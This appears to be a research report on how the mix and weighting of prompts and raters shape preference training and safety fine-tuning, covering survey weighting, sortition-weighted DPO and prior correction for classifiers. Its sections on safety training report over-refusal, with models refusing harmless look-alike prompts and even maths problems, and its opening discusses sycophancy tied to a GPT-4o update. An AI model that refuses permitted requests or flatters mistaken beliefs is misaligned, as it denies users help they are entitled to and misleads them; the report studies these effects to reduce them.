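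A company might reduce sycophancy by changing who rates the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief the prompt expresses. They have not tested this, but it is a reason for caution with users' ratings of their own conversations. OpenAI linked such ratings to a sycophantic update of GPT-4o in 2025.

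The company could also subtract a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that returns agreement to its level before training. In the simple case above, this penalty equals the score gap. Applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement with false claims during training, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

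### How safety training spreads refusals

Experiments on safety training offer more direct evidence, because researchers have changed the mix of prompts and retrained the same model. These experiments show that the mix affects a policy. Most of them use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, rather than training on preference pairs, so the effects could be larger or smaller with DPO or RLHF.

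Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained two Llama models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, often as role play. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreaks and kept the prompts that produced both safe and unsafe answers. They then took the half that most often produced unsafe answers, about 1,200 per model, and paired each prompt with one of the model's own safe responses. A second training set alternated these prompts one to one with harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The control used only ordinary harmless prompts.

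| Model and training | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of look-alikes | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Harmful and look-alike, 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3B, before | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary prompts only | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
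| Harmful prompts only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Harmful and look-alike, 1:1 | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

Training on harmful prompts alone made both models refuse most harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and many ordinary requests. Adding these harmless look-alikes to the training data partly reversed this but lowered safety by a few points. The control shows that fine-tuning itself explains little of the increase in refusals.

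How much these refusals matter depends on the natural distribution of prompts. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a jailbreak and the rest are plain harmless prompts. Over 100,000 messages, training the 8B model on harmful prompts alone would prevent about 9 unsafe answers and cause about 27,500 extra refusals, or about 2,900 refusals for each unsafe answer prevented. The 1:1 mix would cause about 1,500 for each. Whether either ratio is acceptable depends on how harmful an unsafe answer is, but both would look much better on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

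Gupta and colleagues' mixed dataset was twice as large as their harmful one, whereas Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, kept the size at 2,400 examples and changed only the composition. They started from a Llama 8B model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. The harmless examples were borderline prompts, which look harmful enough to trigger a refusal. A language model produced them by rewriting prompts until a safety filter flagged them, and the same model, in a separate role, checked that the requests were still harmless. The table averages the results over several benchmarks.

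| Training set | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half harmful, half borderline | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Borderline only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Replacing the first half of the harmful prompts cut refusals by 29 points and raised unsafe answers by only 2 points. Replacing the rest cut refusals by another 10 points but raised unsafe answers by 23 points. The experiment tested only three compositions, so the best ratio is still unknown and could be above or below one half.

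Adding more harmful prompts did not stop the models from refusing harmless requests. The Llama model refused 52% of harmless requests after training on 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge, a dataset of harmful prompts, and 49% after training on all 19,000. For Qwen3.5-9B-Base, refusals rose from 35% to 40% as the dataset grew. The half-and-half set reduced refusals to 16%, but the model then gave unsafe answers to 9.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 2.8% after training on the full TRIDENT-Edge set. Li and colleagues report that their mix has the best overall score on both models, but that score weights the two kinds of error equally, and a company might consider one worse than the other.

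Refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless look-alikes because the two have similar gradients. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three models on 20,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 harmful ones paired with refusals. As training continued, the models refused more of both the harmful prompts and the look-alikes. The researchers used the similarity between two prompts' gradients to estimate how strongly training on one changes the output for the other. This similarity was high between harmful prompts and look-alikes throughout training. Teaching a model not to explain how to kill a person can therefore also affect its answer to a question about how to kill a Python process.

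### Whether the ratio or the resemblance matters more

The share of harmful prompts in the whole dataset can be misleading, because a model's refusal rate can depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts among those the model does not distinguish. Suppose a model cannot distinguish a harmful role-play prompt from a harmless one, and its training data contain 1,000 harmful role-play prompts and 20,000 ordinary prompts without role play. Harmful prompts are under 5% of the dataset, but every role-play example ends in a refusal, so the model learns to refuse all role-play prompts. Adding another 20,000 ordinary prompts would not change this, but adding 250 harmless role-play prompts would lower the refusal rate for role-play prompts to 80%, and adding 1,000 would lower it to 50%.

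In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how closely harmless training prompts resemble harmful ones. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful training prompts while keeping the rest. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help opening one legally. They then took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had no safety training and trained it on the harmful prompts plus either 248 of these matched prompts or about 22,000 generic ones. They also tried rewrites of the matched prompts that were less similar to the harmful ones.

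| Harmless prompts in training | Refusals of ordinary requests (Koala) | Unsafe answers (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.0% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 generic | 57.2% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Matched, then made less similar | 54.6% | 3.5% |
| Matched, then made much less similar | 60.3% | 4.2% |

The 248 matched prompts prevented far more refusals than 22,000 generic ones, but made the model somewhat less safe. However, the training objective also weights the harmful and harmless examples separately, so the raw counts alone do not give their effective ratio. The absolute refusal rates are also surprisingly high. With generic prompts, the model refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems. Lu and colleagues' Llama model, trained with a similar number of generic prompts from the same source, still answered 59% to 94% of look-alikes, depending on the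 benchmark. Something else in Xue and colleagues' setup therefore probably contributed to the high refusal rates. The last three rows are more informative because they compare versions of the same prompts. In those rows, refusals nearly tripled when the resemblance weakened.

Matched prompts also reduced refusals in reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. On a set of difficult look-alikes, the model refused 57% of requests after training on matched prompts and 98% after training on generic ones. The loss of safety was larger, with unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench rising from 8% to 25%.

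Other experiments found large differences at a fixed ratio. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the hardest jailbreaks in their 1:1 mix with random ones from the same pool, the 8B model's refusals of look-alikes fell from 49% to 30%, while unsafe answers rose from 5.1% to 7.9%. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning for a specific task, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. They kept safety examples at 1% of the added data and chose those where the model's own response was furthest from a safe refusal. Across seven tasks, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of attacks, compared with 59.2% when the safety examples were chosen at random. These figures do not show whether the chosen examples also caused more refusals of harmless prompts.

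Adding a few look-alikes is often not enough. Lu and colleagues added 250 to their 21,000 training prompts. On a benchmark called OR-Bench, the share of look-alikes that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34% to 53%, but Llama-3-8B stayed at 59% and a smaller Qwen model fell from 72% to 69%. Even among the 250 look-alikes they were trained on, the models answered only 74% to 84%. Given the role-play example, one would expect a modest effect, because there were four harmful prompts for every look-alike.

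The same 250 prompts reduced over-refusal more when Lu and colleagues used them in a separate stage before safety training. This stage taught the models to represent harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes differently, without teaching them to answer or refuse either. After the usual safety training, the three models answered 71% to 85% of the OR-Bench prompts and were about as safe as before or safer. Llama's scores on general knowledge tests fell slightly. The gain from the separate stage parallels the earlier result for the reward model with a single length bonus, which needed to tell prompts apart more than it needed new weights.

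The ratio of harmless to unsafe prompts and the resemblance between them both matter, but the evidence supports choosing the right harmless prompts more strongly than finding an ideal overall ratio. Li and colleagues covered the full range of ratios, but they tested only three points and one kind of harmless prompt, so their results can't be compared precisely with the effect of resemblance. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes balancing the unsafe prompts in its training data with safe ones from the same source, and pairing self-harm prompts with templates that encourage using suicide prevention helplines.

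For the company's crisis stratum, look-alikes would include a novelist's question about a suicidal character, a nurse's question about overdose symptoms, and a joke about dying of boredom. The 7,500 pairs in the other strata may contain few of these, so the chatbot could still learn from the balanced dataset to answer them all as emergencies. If the company uses a classifier to decide which prompts need a crisis response, it will also have to adjust that classifier to the natural frequency of crises.

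## Weighting prompts and raters to match a target population

Crisis prompts make up 1% of the company's traffic but a quarter of the terms in the training loss for its balanced dataset. Survey statisticians correct this kind of mismatch by weighting each case in a sample by the number of cases it represents in the population. The company can weight its prompts this way because it selected them by a known rule. It can also weight its raters, although it usually knows less about how they came to take part.

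### Weights from inclusion probabilities

Suppose the company's logs contain a million prompts, split among the strata in their natural proportions. The company draws 2,500 at random from each stratum, collects a preference pair for each prompt, and sets aside 500 pairs per stratum for testing. This leaves 8,000 training pairs, 2,000 from each stratum. An everyday question had a 1 in 300 chance of reaching the training set, so each one in the set stands for 300 logged questions. A crisis prompt had a 1 in 5 chance, so each one in the set stands for 5 logged prompts.

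In 1952 the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson showed that dividing each observed value by its inclusion probability gives an unbiased estimate of a population total. Dividing that total by the population size $N$ gives the mean. A normalized version divides by the sum of the inverse probabilities instead:

$$\hat m_{\mathrm{HT}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{z_i}{\phi_i},\qquad \hat m_{\mathrm{norm}}=\frac{\sum_i z_i/\phi_i}{\sum_i 1/\phi_i}.$$

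Here $z_i$ is the value for case $i$, such as the loss on a pair, and $\phi_i$ is that case's inclusion probability. The normalized estimate has a small bias that disappears as the sample grows, but it is often more stable. Suppose the loss is 0.5 on every pair and a tenth of the labels go missing at random. The normalized estimate is still 0.5, while the Horvitz-Thompson estimate falls to 0.45 unless the company corrects the inclusion probabilities.

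Only the relative size of the weights affects which scores fit best, so it is convenient to scale them to an average of 1:

| Stratum | Logged prompts | Training pairs | Prompts per pair | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 600,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 2.4 |
| Writing | 250,000 | 2,000 | 125 | 1 |
| Programming | 140,000 | 2,000 | 70 | 0.56 |
| Crisis | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 0.04 |

These are the same as the importance weights described earlier.

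### Weighted training losses

To use the weights, the company multiplies each pair's loss by its weight $w_i$ and divides by the total weight:

$$L_w=-\frac{\sum_i w_i\log\sigma(\Delta_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other one. The scores come from the reward model in RLHF and from the policy's probabilities in DPO.

One everyday pair now counts as much as 60 crisis pairs. The company could instead keep the loss unchanged and draw training pairs in proportion to their weights, so that 60% of the draws are everyday questions and 1% are crisis prompts. Both methods give the same gradient on average, although the effect of these weights can fade as a large network trains.

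Training code processes pairs in small batches, and dividing each batch's loss by its total weight partly cancels the weights. A batch that happened to contain only crisis pairs would move the model as much as any other. With 32 pairs per batch, the average weight in a batch has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the distortion is small. With 4 pairs, the standard deviation is 0.44, so dividing by the average weight of the whole dataset is safer.

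### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate it. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of this loss, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{8{,}000^2}{2{,}000\,(2.4^2+1^2+0.56^2+0.04^2)}\approx 4{,}520.$$

The 8,000 weighted pairs therefore provide roughly as much information about overall traffic as 4,520 pairs drawn from it at random. Collecting more crisis pairs would hardly help, since the 2,000 everyday pairs carry 60% of the weight.

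This loss applies to quantities that all the strata share, such as an overall preference rate or a single length bonus in a crude reward model. A model with separate parameters for crisis prompts still learns them from 2,000 equally weighted pairs.

Whether weighting is worth the loss of precision depends on how much the strata differ. Suppose the company wants to know how often raters prefer one kind of answer across all its traffic. Weighting raises the standard error from about 0.56 to 0.74 percentage points, but the unweighted estimate is biased because it describes the balanced mixture. Weighting reduces the total error if this bias exceeds $\sqrt{0.74^2-0.56^2}$, or about 0.5 points. With 800 pairs, the threshold is 1.5 points. If the true rates in the four strata are 70%, 60%, 50% and 20%, the balanced mixture gives 50% and natural traffic 64%. This 14-point bias is far above both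 thresholds, so weighting is worthwhile with either number of pairs.

### Post-stratification and raking for raters

Standard preference modeling treats each label as a random draw from the whole population, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out. Volunteers and crowdworkers are not drawn at random, and their inclusion probabilities are unknown. Post-stratification avoids the need for these probabilities by giving each rater in group $g$ the weight $w_g=P_g/S_g$, where $P_g$ is the group's share of the population and $S_g$ its share of the raters.

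In the earlier example, raters under 30 preferred a casual reply 70% of the time, older raters preferred it 40% of the time, and 80% of the raters were under 30. If only 20% of the target population is under 30, each younger rater gets a weight of 0.25 and each older rater a weight of 4. The estimated preference for the casual reply then falls from 64% to 46%, so it is no longer the majority preference.

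A pair's total weight is its prompt weight times its rater weight, provided the same mix of raters judges every stratum. If clinicians rate all the crisis prompts, the company has to calculate that stratum's rater weights separately.

Post-stratifying on several characteristics requires the population share of every combination, such as women under 30 with a degree. Raking requires only the totals for each characteristic, called its margin. It scales the weights to match one margin, then the next, and repeats until the weights match all of them. The table shows 100 raters and a population that is 30% under 30 and 50% female.

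| Group | Raters | After matching age | After matching gender | Final | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 30 | 50 | 21.4 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 0.32 |
| Women under 30 | 20 | 8.6 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 0.69 |
| Men 30 and over | 20 | 46.7 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 1.69 |
| Women 30 and over | 10 | 23.3 | 36.6 | 36.2 | 3.62 |

Matching gender pushes the share of people under 30 slightly off its target, to 29.2%, and further rounds correct it. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (2020) addresses the more general problem of finding weights that reproduce the desired averages while staying as even as possible. When the targets are a set of margins, raking finds the most even weights, as measured by entropy.

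Raking can match the population on each attribute separately and still get the combinations wrong. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared a million synthetic profiles of Koreans with the country's population register by sex, age group and province. Before adjustment, 1.81% of the profiles would have had to move to another combination to match the register. Raking reduced this to 0.73%, and post-stratification reduced it to zero. The initial gap ranged from 0.75% to 2.22% depending on which month's register was the target, so a company should check the date of its population figures.

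Pew Research Center's *Weighting Online Opt In Samples* (2018), which drew on more than 30,000 interviews, found that more elaborate methods offer little improvement over raking. Matching keeps the respondents who most resemble members of a representative sample. It did better than raking only when there were at least 3,500 respondents to choose from, and its average bias was at most 0.3 points lower. Propensity weighting, which models who takes part, never did better than raking.

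The choice of characteristics to weight on may matter more. When Pew Research Center compared nine opt-in samples, the least biased one had weights based on internet use, voter registration, party and ideology as well as basic demographics. It also used a more complex procedure, so the extra characteristics may not explain all of its advantage. For chatbot raters, a company might add profession or experience with AI, if these predict which responses people prefer.

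### Trimming extreme weights

Large weights let a few raters determine the result, so survey researchers often trim them by setting a maximum. This lowers the variance but moves the estimate back toward the unweighted sample. In the example with 1,000 raters, capping the older raters' weight at 2 has the following effect:

| Weights (under 30, older) | Older raters' share of the weight | Prefer the casual reply | Effective sample size |
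|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted (1, 1) | 20% | 64% | 1,000 |
| Trimmed (0.25, 2) | 67% | 50% | 424 |
| Full (0.25, 4) | 80% | 46% | 308 |

Trimming the weights reduces the standard error from 2.9 to 2.4 points but adds a bias of 4 points. This raises the total error from 2.9 to 4.7 points, so the full weights are better here. With only 100 raters, trimming is slightly better, with a total error of 8.7 points compared with 9.0 for the full weights.

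*Sample Design and Cross-sectional Weights for the Brazilian PCSVDF-Mulher Study* (2023) describes a full weighting sequence for a survey on intimate partner violence. The researchers multiplied the inverse selection probabilities from each stage, corrected for nonresponse, and trimmed outliers. They then raked to population totals, scaled the weights to an average of 1, trimmed again, and rescaled. The order matters because each trim disturbs the margins or the average. Song and Hong report that Korean election polls may use weighting ratios only between 0.7 and 1.5. The company's everyday and crisis weights fall far outside that range, but it chose the imbalance deliberately and knows the selection probabilities. Large weights for raters are more worrying because a few volunteers then represent many people who did not take part.

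### Empty cells and unusual volunteers

PRISM, the dataset behind the example about the South African president, shows how hard it is to recruit a balanced group of raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people through the crowdwork platform Prolific for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants described their background and what they wanted from an AI model, then talked with 21 models. They wrote each opening prompt themselves, rated up to four responses on a sliding scale, and continued with the model they had rated highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

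The researchers aimed for samples matching the UK and US censuses, and for similar numbers from each of the world's other regions. But 65% of participants were White, half were under 35, and 42% were born in the UK or the US. Rebalancing the US sample by age, gender and ethnicity together reduced it from 297 eligible people to 230, and some groups' shares still differed from the census by about 7 percentage points. Matching the census in a sample of 300 would have required 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24. The sample contained no Asian women aged 45 to 54.

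Post-stratification fails for an empty cell like this because it would have to divide by zero. Raking still runs, but in effect it gives the missing women's weight to Asian women of other ages and to other people aged 45 to 54. Merging neighboring cells does much the same thing but makes the substitution explicit. In either case, the company assumes that these substitutes share the missing group's preferences, and it can test that only by recruiting people from that group.

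Even a cell with plenty of raters can bias the estimate if its volunteers differ from the other people in that group. Suppose the older volunteers prefer the casual reply 40% of the time, but older people in general prefer it 75% of the time. The true population rate is then 74%. The unweighted estimate of 64% is 10 points too low, and the weighted estimate of 46% is 28 points too low, because weighting gives the unrepresentative older volunteers more influence. Pew Research Center cites two comparisons in which demographic weighting often reduced the bias of opt-in samples only minimally and sometimes increased it.

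Weighting also doesn't correct errors in the labels. Weighting methods assume accurate responses, but *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that opt-in surveys contain significant measurement error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which tested PRISM and another dataset, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts. If an inconsistent rater belongs to a rare group, weighting amplifies the noise in that rater's labels.

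### PAIR

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether weighting annotators improves a trained model. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), computes post-stratification weights, scales them, rounds them to whole numbers, and includes each annotation in the training data that many times.

The experiment used 3,000 tweets that people had labeled for offensive language and hate speech. From these labels the researchers simulated a population with equal numbers of two kinds of annotator. Type A was less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and type B more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. They then trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on four versions of the data:

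| Dataset | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

For offensive language, the unbalanced data made the predicted probabilities less accurate, and the error grew with the difference between the two types. PAIR reduced the error to about the level of the representative data. The F1 score, which measures only yes-or-no decisions, barely differed among the four versions. A company that checks only how often its reward model picks the right response could overlook a similar problem, because that check ignores the size of the score gap, which affects policy training.

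Copying labels does not add information. Each tweet in the PAIR dataset has 12 labels, 9 originals and 3 copies, which by Kish's formula are as informative as 8 equally weighted labels.

PAIR did not improve predictions for hate speech, which Eckman and colleagues attribute partly to its rarity. The way they measured error probably also contributed. Suppose 5% of the original annotators saw hate speech in a tweet, and the simulation lowers that rate by 20 points for type A annotators and raises it by 20 points for type B. Type A's rate stops at zero and type B's rises to 25%, so a simulated population split equally between them averages 12.5%. The test still compares predictions with the original 5%, so the unbalanced data, which have twice as many type A labels and average 8.3%, appear more accurate. On ambiguous tweets, which avoid this problem, PAIR gave more promising results for hate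 speech too.

The simulation favors weighting because an annotator's type explains all the systematic differences between annotators, and the researchers know everyone's type. People within real groups differ more from one another. The experiment also trained a classifier on individual labels, so it does not show how much PAIR would help with preference pairs.

### Democratic Preference Optimization

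Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied rater weights directly to DPO. Their framework, Democratic Preference Optimization, is based on the lottery that organizers use to select citizens' assemblies. The lottery draws panels that meet demographic quotas, while making the lowest chance of selection for any person as high as possible. In the "hard panel" scheme, the researchers draw one panel and train only on its members' preferences. In the "soft panel" scheme, they keep all the raters and weight each one by the probability $\phi_i$ that the lottery would select them.

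Horvitz-Thompson weighting divides by the probability of being selected into the existing data, whereas this method multiplies by the probability of being selected into the panel the researchers want. If a lottery fills 20 seats from 800 younger raters and 80 seats from 200 older ones, each younger rater has a 2.5% chance of selection and each older rater has a 40% chance. The older raters' chance is 16 times as high, the same ratio as between the post-stratification weights of 4 and 0.25.

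Let $L_i$ be the average loss over rater $i$'s pairs and $k$ the size of the panel $S$. Each rater has a chance $\phi_i$ of being on the panel, so the expected hard-panel loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}L_i\Big]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\phi_i L_i.$$

The right side is the soft-panel loss, so both schemes target the same mix of people, and the hard panel is a random sample from what the soft panel averages.

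Sana and colleagues drew a panel of 145 from 1,394 PRISM raters, using quotas based on US population figures for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They evaluated the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 broadly representative US adults had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions per principle and ranked the models' answers five times. The score below is the average number of rival models, out of four, that each 8-billion-parameter model beat.

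| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Uses of each pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | About 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's rebalanced US sample | 230 | 9,541 | About 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The order was the same at all three sizes. At 8 billion parameters, the hard-panel model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of direct comparisons, and the soft-panel model beat it in 52.0%. Sana and colleagues conclude that making the sample representative during collection works better than correcting it later.

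The experiment does not isolate that effect. Both schemes use data that Kirk and colleagues had already collected, so selecting the panel is also a correction made after data collection. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part in PRISM's US study. Both schemes also target the same mix of people, so representativeness cannot explain why one did so much better than the other.

Dataset size is a plausible alternative explanation, because the trained models' scores rise as the number of pairs falls. All the models received the same number of training steps, so the hard-panel model trained on each pair about ten times as often as the soft-panel model. Sana and colleagues partly addressed this by stopping training early on the two small datasets, when the model's parameters had changed about as much as they did with the large ones. The order of the scores stayed the same, but the hard-panel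 model still trained on each pair about 12 times. The panel may also have been a lucky draw, because the researchers drew only one and their confidence intervals do not include variation between panels.

A fairer test would compare models trained on several representative panels and several random panels of 145 raters. If the random panels did equally well, the advantage would come from using a small dataset. Testing the claim about collection would require recruiting a new representative panel and comparing it with a weighted volunteer sample of similar cost.

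The comparison between the soft panel and the unweighted data is cleaner because both use the same pairs for the same number of steps. It suggests that weighting helps slightly. However, the soft panel also gives raters in the same group equal influence, regardless of how many pairs each supplied, so the 2-point advantage may not come from the demographic weights alone.

Recruiting representative raters is still useful because it can fill empty cells and keeps the weights nearly equal. In the age example, 308 representative raters would give as precise an estimate as 1,000 weighted volunteers.

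### Whose preferences count

Rater weights determine which groups form the majority, and policy training can then exaggerate the majority's preference, as it can a preference for lists or jargon. Weighting lowers the preference for the casual reply from 64% to 46%. If the reference policy writes casual and formal replies equally often and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy's use of the casual reply falls from 99.7% to 17%. Neither policy uses the two replies in close to the proportions that raters prefer them. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that without a KL penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning produce a policy that always gives the majority's preferred response, however small the majority. They propose a method that gives each group's favorite response a probability more in line with the group's size.

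Choosing which characteristics to match is also a judgment about which differences matter. Sana and colleagues set quotas for religion and marital status but not for political views, so their panel could lean politically to one side and still meet every quota. Giving equal influence to each rater rather than to each comparison is another such judgment, like counting users instead of conversations.

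A representative panel does not always produce the highest average satisfaction. Using PRISM's US sample, Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 people, with each panel choosing one model for everyone. Panels of only men tended to choose worse models for the population as a whole than representative panels did. Panels of only White people tended to choose models with slightly higher average satisfaction, but non-White participants were worse off, which the average alone does not show. Even the most popular model was the first choice of at most 45% of participants when they compared it with three others.

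Training a model to adapt to each user would avoid imposing the majority's preferences on everyone. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) tested this by inviting 530 of the original participants back two years later. They compared a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences with one that had also learned from their own past ratings. They preferred both to the original model, but the personalized version was only marginally better than the pooled one.

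## Correcting for labels that were balanced or filtered

Weights for prompts and raters correct for which prompts and raters were sampled, but not for selection that depends on the labels. For example, a company might collect equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts to train a classifier, or keep only the comparisons on which its raters agree. A simple adjustment can correct for the balancing if the company knows how common harmful prompts are in deployment. The agreement filter is harder to correct for because it distorts each preference by a different amount.

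### Where the balance of labels matters

Class balance matters when a label has a fixed meaning, such as thumbs up or down, harmful or harmless, or a tie. It needs no correction in ordinary preference pairs, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary.

Balancing pairs by what the winning response contains also changes what a reward model learns. In the earlier example of crisis pairs, balancing reduced the odds in favor of recommending professional help from 9:1 to 1:1, so a reward model would learn that raters are indifferent. Adding $\ln 9=2.20$ to the score of the response that recommends help restores the preference.

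### Prior correction

Suppose the company trains a classifier to detect harmful prompts. Let $g(x)$ be its output for prompt $x$, $\bar c$ the share of harmful prompts in training, and $\tau$ their share in deployment. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prompt is harmful equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how much more likely its text is among harmful prompts than among harmless ones. Under label shift that second factor stays the same, so only the starting odds need replacing. The corrected probability $p(x)$ satisfies

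$$\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}\cdot\frac{\tau/(1-\tau)}{\bar c/(1-\bar c)}.$$

If the company trained on equal classes, an output of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. If 1% of deployment prompts are harmful, the correction multiplies these odds by 1/99, which gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of 0.083. The table also includes a share of 0.05%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of messages with signs of suicidal thinking.

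| Classifier's output | Corrected, 1% harmful | Corrected, 0.05% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% | 0.45% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 33% |

The correction never changes which of two prompts scores higher, so a company that only needs a cutoff can skip the correction and choose the cutoff on data with natural class shares. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) describes safety classifiers trained on data resampled to raise the harmful share from 3.6% to 20%. An output of 0.5 from such a classifier corresponds to a natural probability of about 13%, so a cutoff of 0.5 would flag every prompt with at least that probability of being harmful, not only those above 50%.

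A cutoff chosen on unrepresentative data can fail badly. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a classifier for five kinds of unsafe Polish text, warns that a benchmark without safe text gives misleading cutoffs. With new cutoffs from data that included safe text, the classifier wrongly flagged 5.5% of safe texts. At that rate, if 1% of the company's messages were unsafe, false alarms would outnumber unsafe messages by more than five to one. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a second review confirmed only 2.7% of 975 web documents that a classifier had flagged as severely harmful. Such low precision is common when the target class is rare, although a weak classifier can also cause it.

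### Adjusting the intercept or weighting the classes

Political scientists face the same problem when they study wars. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, use a dataset of 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful cases, which can save up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection. The researcher then fits an ordinary logistic regression and subtracts

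$$\ln\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar c}{1-\bar c}\right]$$

from its intercept. This is prior correction on the log-odds scale. For the harm classifier, the company would subtract $\ln 99=4.60$ from the log-odds of every output.

Only the intercept needs adjusting because the sampling depends only on the class. Such sampling multiplies the odds by the same factor for every input, which adds a constant to the log-odds and leaves the effect of each feature unchanged. Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden (2006) show in *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples* that the same holds for multinomial logit, the standard extension of logistic regression to more than two classes, if each class has its own constant.

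It generally fails for nested logit, which treats some options as closer substitutes than others. Bierlaire and colleagues simulated travelers choosing between a train, a proposed high-speed train and a car. They oversampled travelers who chose the ordinary train, who made up 13% of the population but 60% of the sample. Most of the nested logit estimates, including the effects of travel time and cost, differed significantly from the true values.

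The alternative is to weight the classes during training, a method King and Zeng credit to Manski and Lerman's *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (1977). Each harmful example gets the weight $\tau/\bar c$ and each harmless one $(1-\tau)/(1-\bar c)$. In the example these are 0.02 and 1.98, so a harmless prompt counts 99 times as much as a harmful one. The classifier then learns deployment probabilities and needs no further correction.

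With a correct model, both methods approach the same answer as the data grow, and prior correction is somewhat more precise. With a wrong model they can differ a great deal. Suppose the classifier sees only how many alarming words a prompt contains, and the log-odds of harm must rise by the same amount for each word. In reality, a second word adds little. Per 100,000 prompts, 90,000 contain no alarming word, 8,000 contain one, and 2,000 contain two. With unlimited data, the two methods give these results:

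| Alarming words | True share harmful | Prior correction | Class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| One | 8.8% | 5.8% | 3.1% |
| Two | 10.0% | 74.2% | 21.4% |
| All prompts | 1.0% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Prior correction predicts twice as many harmful prompts as there are and greatly overestimates the risk for prompts with two words. The weighted classifier predicts the correct total and is more accurate for prompts with two words, but less accurate for the others. A classifier with a separate parameter for each row would be correct under either method.

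*The Logit Model and Response-Based Samples* (1989) argues on these grounds that researchers should avoid the unweighted fit unless they really believe the logistic model is correct. Even if the model is wrong, the weighted fit can still be interpreted as the best available predictor of its kind for the population. King and Zeng also favor weighting in most cases where the population share is known. They add that the usual formula for the weighted fit's standard errors is severely biased, so the company would have to use a corrected one.

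Neither method works if the company selects inputs differently for each class. King and Zeng give the example of a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. The two groups also differ in their willingness to seek care and find a specialist, so a researcher would mistake these traits for causes of cancer.

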